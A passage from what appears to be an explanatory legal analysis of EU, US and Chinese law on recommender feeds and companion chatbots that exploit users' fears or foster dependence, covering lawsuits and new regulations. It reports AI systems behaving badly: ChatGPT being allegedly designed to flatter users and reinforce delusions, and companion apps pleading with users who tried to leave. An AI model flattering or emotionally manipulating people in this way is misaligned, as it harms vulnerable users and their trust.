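Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, so the word "purposefully" doesn't exempt the app. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines cover techniques that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, including personalised messages that exploit an individual's weak points. They also treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have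 control over it. The woman's case therefore depends partly on whether the app shows her why it recommends these videos and stops recommending them when she marks them as unwanted.

The company could also rely on the guidelines' exception for incidental behaviour, but that would be much harder if its own tests had shown that anxious users get more alarming videos.

For the distortion test, the scans are a better example than watching one more video, because people often watch more than they planned to. A lawyer would need evidence that the feed led her to book the scans, and that it impaired her judgment instead of just giving her a reason to worry. The guidelines call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The company could provide the best evidence by comparing anxious users of the normal feed with similar users whose feed does not use viewing time.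 If both groups book equally many scans, the claim will be hard to prove.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also become significant as they accumulate. One evening of unease wouldn't count, but months of worsening anxiety might, especially if thousands of users experienced it.

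On these facts the woman has an arguable but not a strong case, because both the technique and the impairment are open to dispute. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the ban more broadly or more narrowly than they do.

### Why an ordinary fear is not on the list

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities with the aim or effect of materially distorting her behaviour and causing significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative or deceptive technique, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or, in EPR's summary, a "specific socio-economic situation".

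Fear of illness is none of these. The guidelines say that loneliness and grievances, which anyone may experience, don't count as a specific social or economic situation, though exploiting them could still fall under the ban on manipulation. The same reasoning would exclude an ordinary fear. The guidelines do count long-term mental impairments as disabilities, so the same feed could be treated differently depending on who is watching:

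| User of the same app | Does the vulnerability ban cover her? |
|---|---|
| An adult who worries about illness | No, unless something else on the list applies |
| An adult with severe, long-lasting health anxiety | Possibly, if the disorder amounts to a disability |
| A 13-year-old who is afraid of illness | Possibly, if her age makes her easier to influence |
| An adult in extreme poverty, shown advertisements for useless tests | Possibly, if the poverty makes her easier to exploit |

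In the last three cases, a regulator would still have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The company could break the ban even if it didn't know that a user had a disorder, because the ban covers effects as well as aims. An assessor who tests the app only with healthy adults has therefore not tested it against this ban.

### Addictive design in the EU

The Digital Services Act may be more useful in the woman's case because a regulator can enforce it without proving that the app harmed any particular person. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the serious risks their services pose, including risks to mental well-being. They must also offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. If the woman's app is smaller, these duties don't apply.

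The Commission has begun to use this law against design features. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations break the law, and TikTok denied this. In July it reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer, not a ruling.

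Data protection law may apply too. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal something sensitive. An app that labelled the woman "health-anxious" would therefore probably need her explicit consent, or another of the law's few exceptions. It's less clear whether a table of minutes watched, with no label, counts as health data.

The current consumer law, from 2005, already bans some aggressive selling, such as exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment. But a regulator normally has to show that the practice was likely to change a consumer's decision. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace this law with a Digital Fairness Act. According to The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, breaking the proposed rules on addictive design would be unfair in itself, so a regulator would not have to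 show that it distorted a consumer's decision.

The proposal would let users switch off endless scrolling and autoplay. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that it would also restrict personalised advertising and pricing that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes the Commission's concern about personalisation mainly in terms of purchases. An advertisement for a private scan, aimed at the woman because she is afraid, would fit that description better than the alarming videos around it.

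Several members of the European Parliament object that adults would get only an off switch. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, calling this a "historic mistake". The critics are probably right that few people would use the switch, since hardly anyone hid "like" counts on Meta's apps when that was optional. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so no company has to follow it yet.

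### American law on chatbots

If the woman lived in Los Angeles, no federal law like Article 5 would protect her, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury. Her lawyer could argue that she couldn't avoid the injury because she couldn't see the pattern, and the company would answer that she could have closed the app.

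In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. These are the right questions, but the inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

States have moved faster. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its main requirements are:

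- The operator must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled.
- It must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm.
- If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. The law doesn't cover a video feed. It might cover a chatbot that the woman confides in every night, but it wouldn't stop that chatbot from reassuring her about the same symptom indefinitely.

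Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a crisis procedure and to regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human. A Washington State law passed in 2026, due to take effect in January 2027, addresses the concern about engagement more directly. It targets manipulative techniques used on minors, such as prompting a child to return for emotional support. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them.

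### The social media trials of 2026

American lawyers have had more success with older laws on negligence and consumer protection. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently and failed to warn users of the risks. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta must pay 70% of the total.

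K.G.M.'s lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. They didn't have to prove that the apps alone caused her depression. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is more like television, and that she had watched its short videos for an average of one minute a day. The verdict concerns one person, so it can't establish how often these apps harm people.

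In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed the following week (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

New Mexico won a much larger sum. A jury decided in March that Meta had broken the state's consumer law with deceptive and unconscionable practices. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* explains how it reached the penalty:

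75,000 violations × $5,000 = $375 million

In August a judge also found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that $420 million of this will pay for treatment for young people, and that the order limits the hours people under 17 can spend on Meta's apps.

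Most of the other cases have ended in settlements:

| Case | Result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict, $6 million | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta, over harm to children | Jury verdict and judge's order, $942 million in total | Meta has said it will appeal |
| Nearly every US state against Meta | Settlement, about $17 billion to $18 billion | Agreed in August, a few days into a trial |
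| Two teenagers against Meta and Snap | Settlements with both companies | Ended during jury selection |
| School districts against YouTube | Reported settlement, about $3 billion | Agreed in principle but not final |

Scripps News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (2026) puts the settlement at $17 billion, while The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion. The settlement includes a two-hour daily limit on scrolling for teenagers. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) adds that part of the deal depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes. The same article mentions a $25 billion order against Meta in New Mexico, but that was in a data privacy case, separate from the one about children.

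The second Los Angeles trial would have put the theory before a new jury, but Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled at the beginning of November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The News International's *YouTube nears $3B deal with US school districts over addiction claims, report* (2026) says the YouTube deal needs a majority of the school districts to sign. The next federal trial over schools, against Meta, TikTok and Snap, is due in February 2027. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so a settlement doesn't establish that its product harmed anyone.

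### Why plaintiffs attack the design

Section 230 of a 1996 federal law protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment also limits what a court can order a company to show or hide. So K.G.M.'s lawyers challenged infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, and the court told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen. Thubron notes in *Jury reaches verdict in social media addiction trial* that Judge Carolyn Kuhl had already ruled that Section 230 does not automatically block claims about design.

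Even when a state wins, these protections limit what a court can change. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that the New Mexico judge repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he couldn't order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. Meta has to pay for treatment but can keep the ranking algorithm that the state blamed for part of the harm.

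This makes the illness case harder to win than an ordinary addiction case. A lawyer can describe infinite scroll without mentioning what the woman saw, because it would keep her watching cookery videos too. But she was harmed because the videos were about tumours, so the company would answer that her complaint is really about other people's videos, and that choosing which of them to show is a form of editing.

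American courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, which Section 230 didn't protect. In 2025 another appeals court applied Section 230 to Facebook's recommendations and dismissed the claims against it. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that the First Amendment protects platforms when they curate posts by their own standards, but it didn't decide whether this covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. The woman's app is close to that kind of feed, so a company that says it merely follows viewing time may weaken its free-speech defence.

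### Suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Section 230 is a less obvious defence for a chatbot company, because the company's own system writes the replies. Plaintiffs still base claims on the chatbot's design, partly because American product liability law covers defective products more readily than harmful ideas.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue, treating the app as a product for the claims about its design. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several brought by other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

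The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, made similar claims against OpenAI. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits in California that month accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o without adequate safety measures, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies demanding better protection against "sycophantic and delusional" replies.

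On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) points out that each of the eight filed in its own courts, so different judges could reach different conclusions about the same product.

Eight US states are suing OpenAI, claiming that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot therefore reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous behaviour. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they accuse the company of misleading people about safety and creating a public nuisance. Besides money, they want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it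 can ensure they are aligned with human values. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska also relies on a newer law about designing online services for children.

Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that OpenAI points to its age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders, and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. No court has yet decided whether the eight states' claims are true. OpenAI has admitted that one version of GPT-4o was too sycophantic, which supports the claim about agreeable design. The states would still need evidence of what OpenAI told the public and what harm the design caused.

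A product that makes people more afraid could violate consumer law if it doesn't match the company's promises. Suppose a company advertised a health chatbot as good for anxious people, while its own data showed that they came back every night more frightened. The advertising would be misleading, and a state could pursue the company without showing that it had meant to frighten anyone.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

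China has rules specifically for AI that acts like a person. Five government bodies issued the Interim Measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) says the measures cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude tools for customer service, work, education and research. Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up when someone seems dependent, and intervene in a crisis.

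香港中通社's news report *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) says that China's rules on humanlike AI services prohibit providers from making it a goal to control users' psychology or induce dependence, and from producing content that panders excessively to users. The rule about goals could be hard to enforce against a system that uses return visits as a training signal, because the company's documents need not mention dependence. A regulator would have to examine which metric the company uses and what the system does to increase it.

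Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) also reports a ban on using emotional manipulation to induce irrational decisions. Services may not generate content that could trigger extreme emotional responses in minors, which is closer to an explicit reference to fear than the wording of Article 5. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a Turkish article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says the Chinese rules forbid designs that make it hard to end a conversation. That ban would probably cover the companion apps that pleaded with users who said goodbye.

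The woman's video feed would fall outside these rules because it offers no emotional interaction. Separate Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, apply to feeds. They forbid algorithms that induce addiction and require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations.

The maximum fine for a companion service, for violations that seriously harm someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company. The authorities can also stop a service from accepting new users or shut it down. The rules have still had visible effects. *Global Times' New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions (2026)*, from a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao apps have suspended their features for creating virtual companions, and that some minors have found ways around the age limits. A 16-year-old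 told the paper he used to talk to Doubao about problems he didn't know whom else to tell, but stopped using it after the change.
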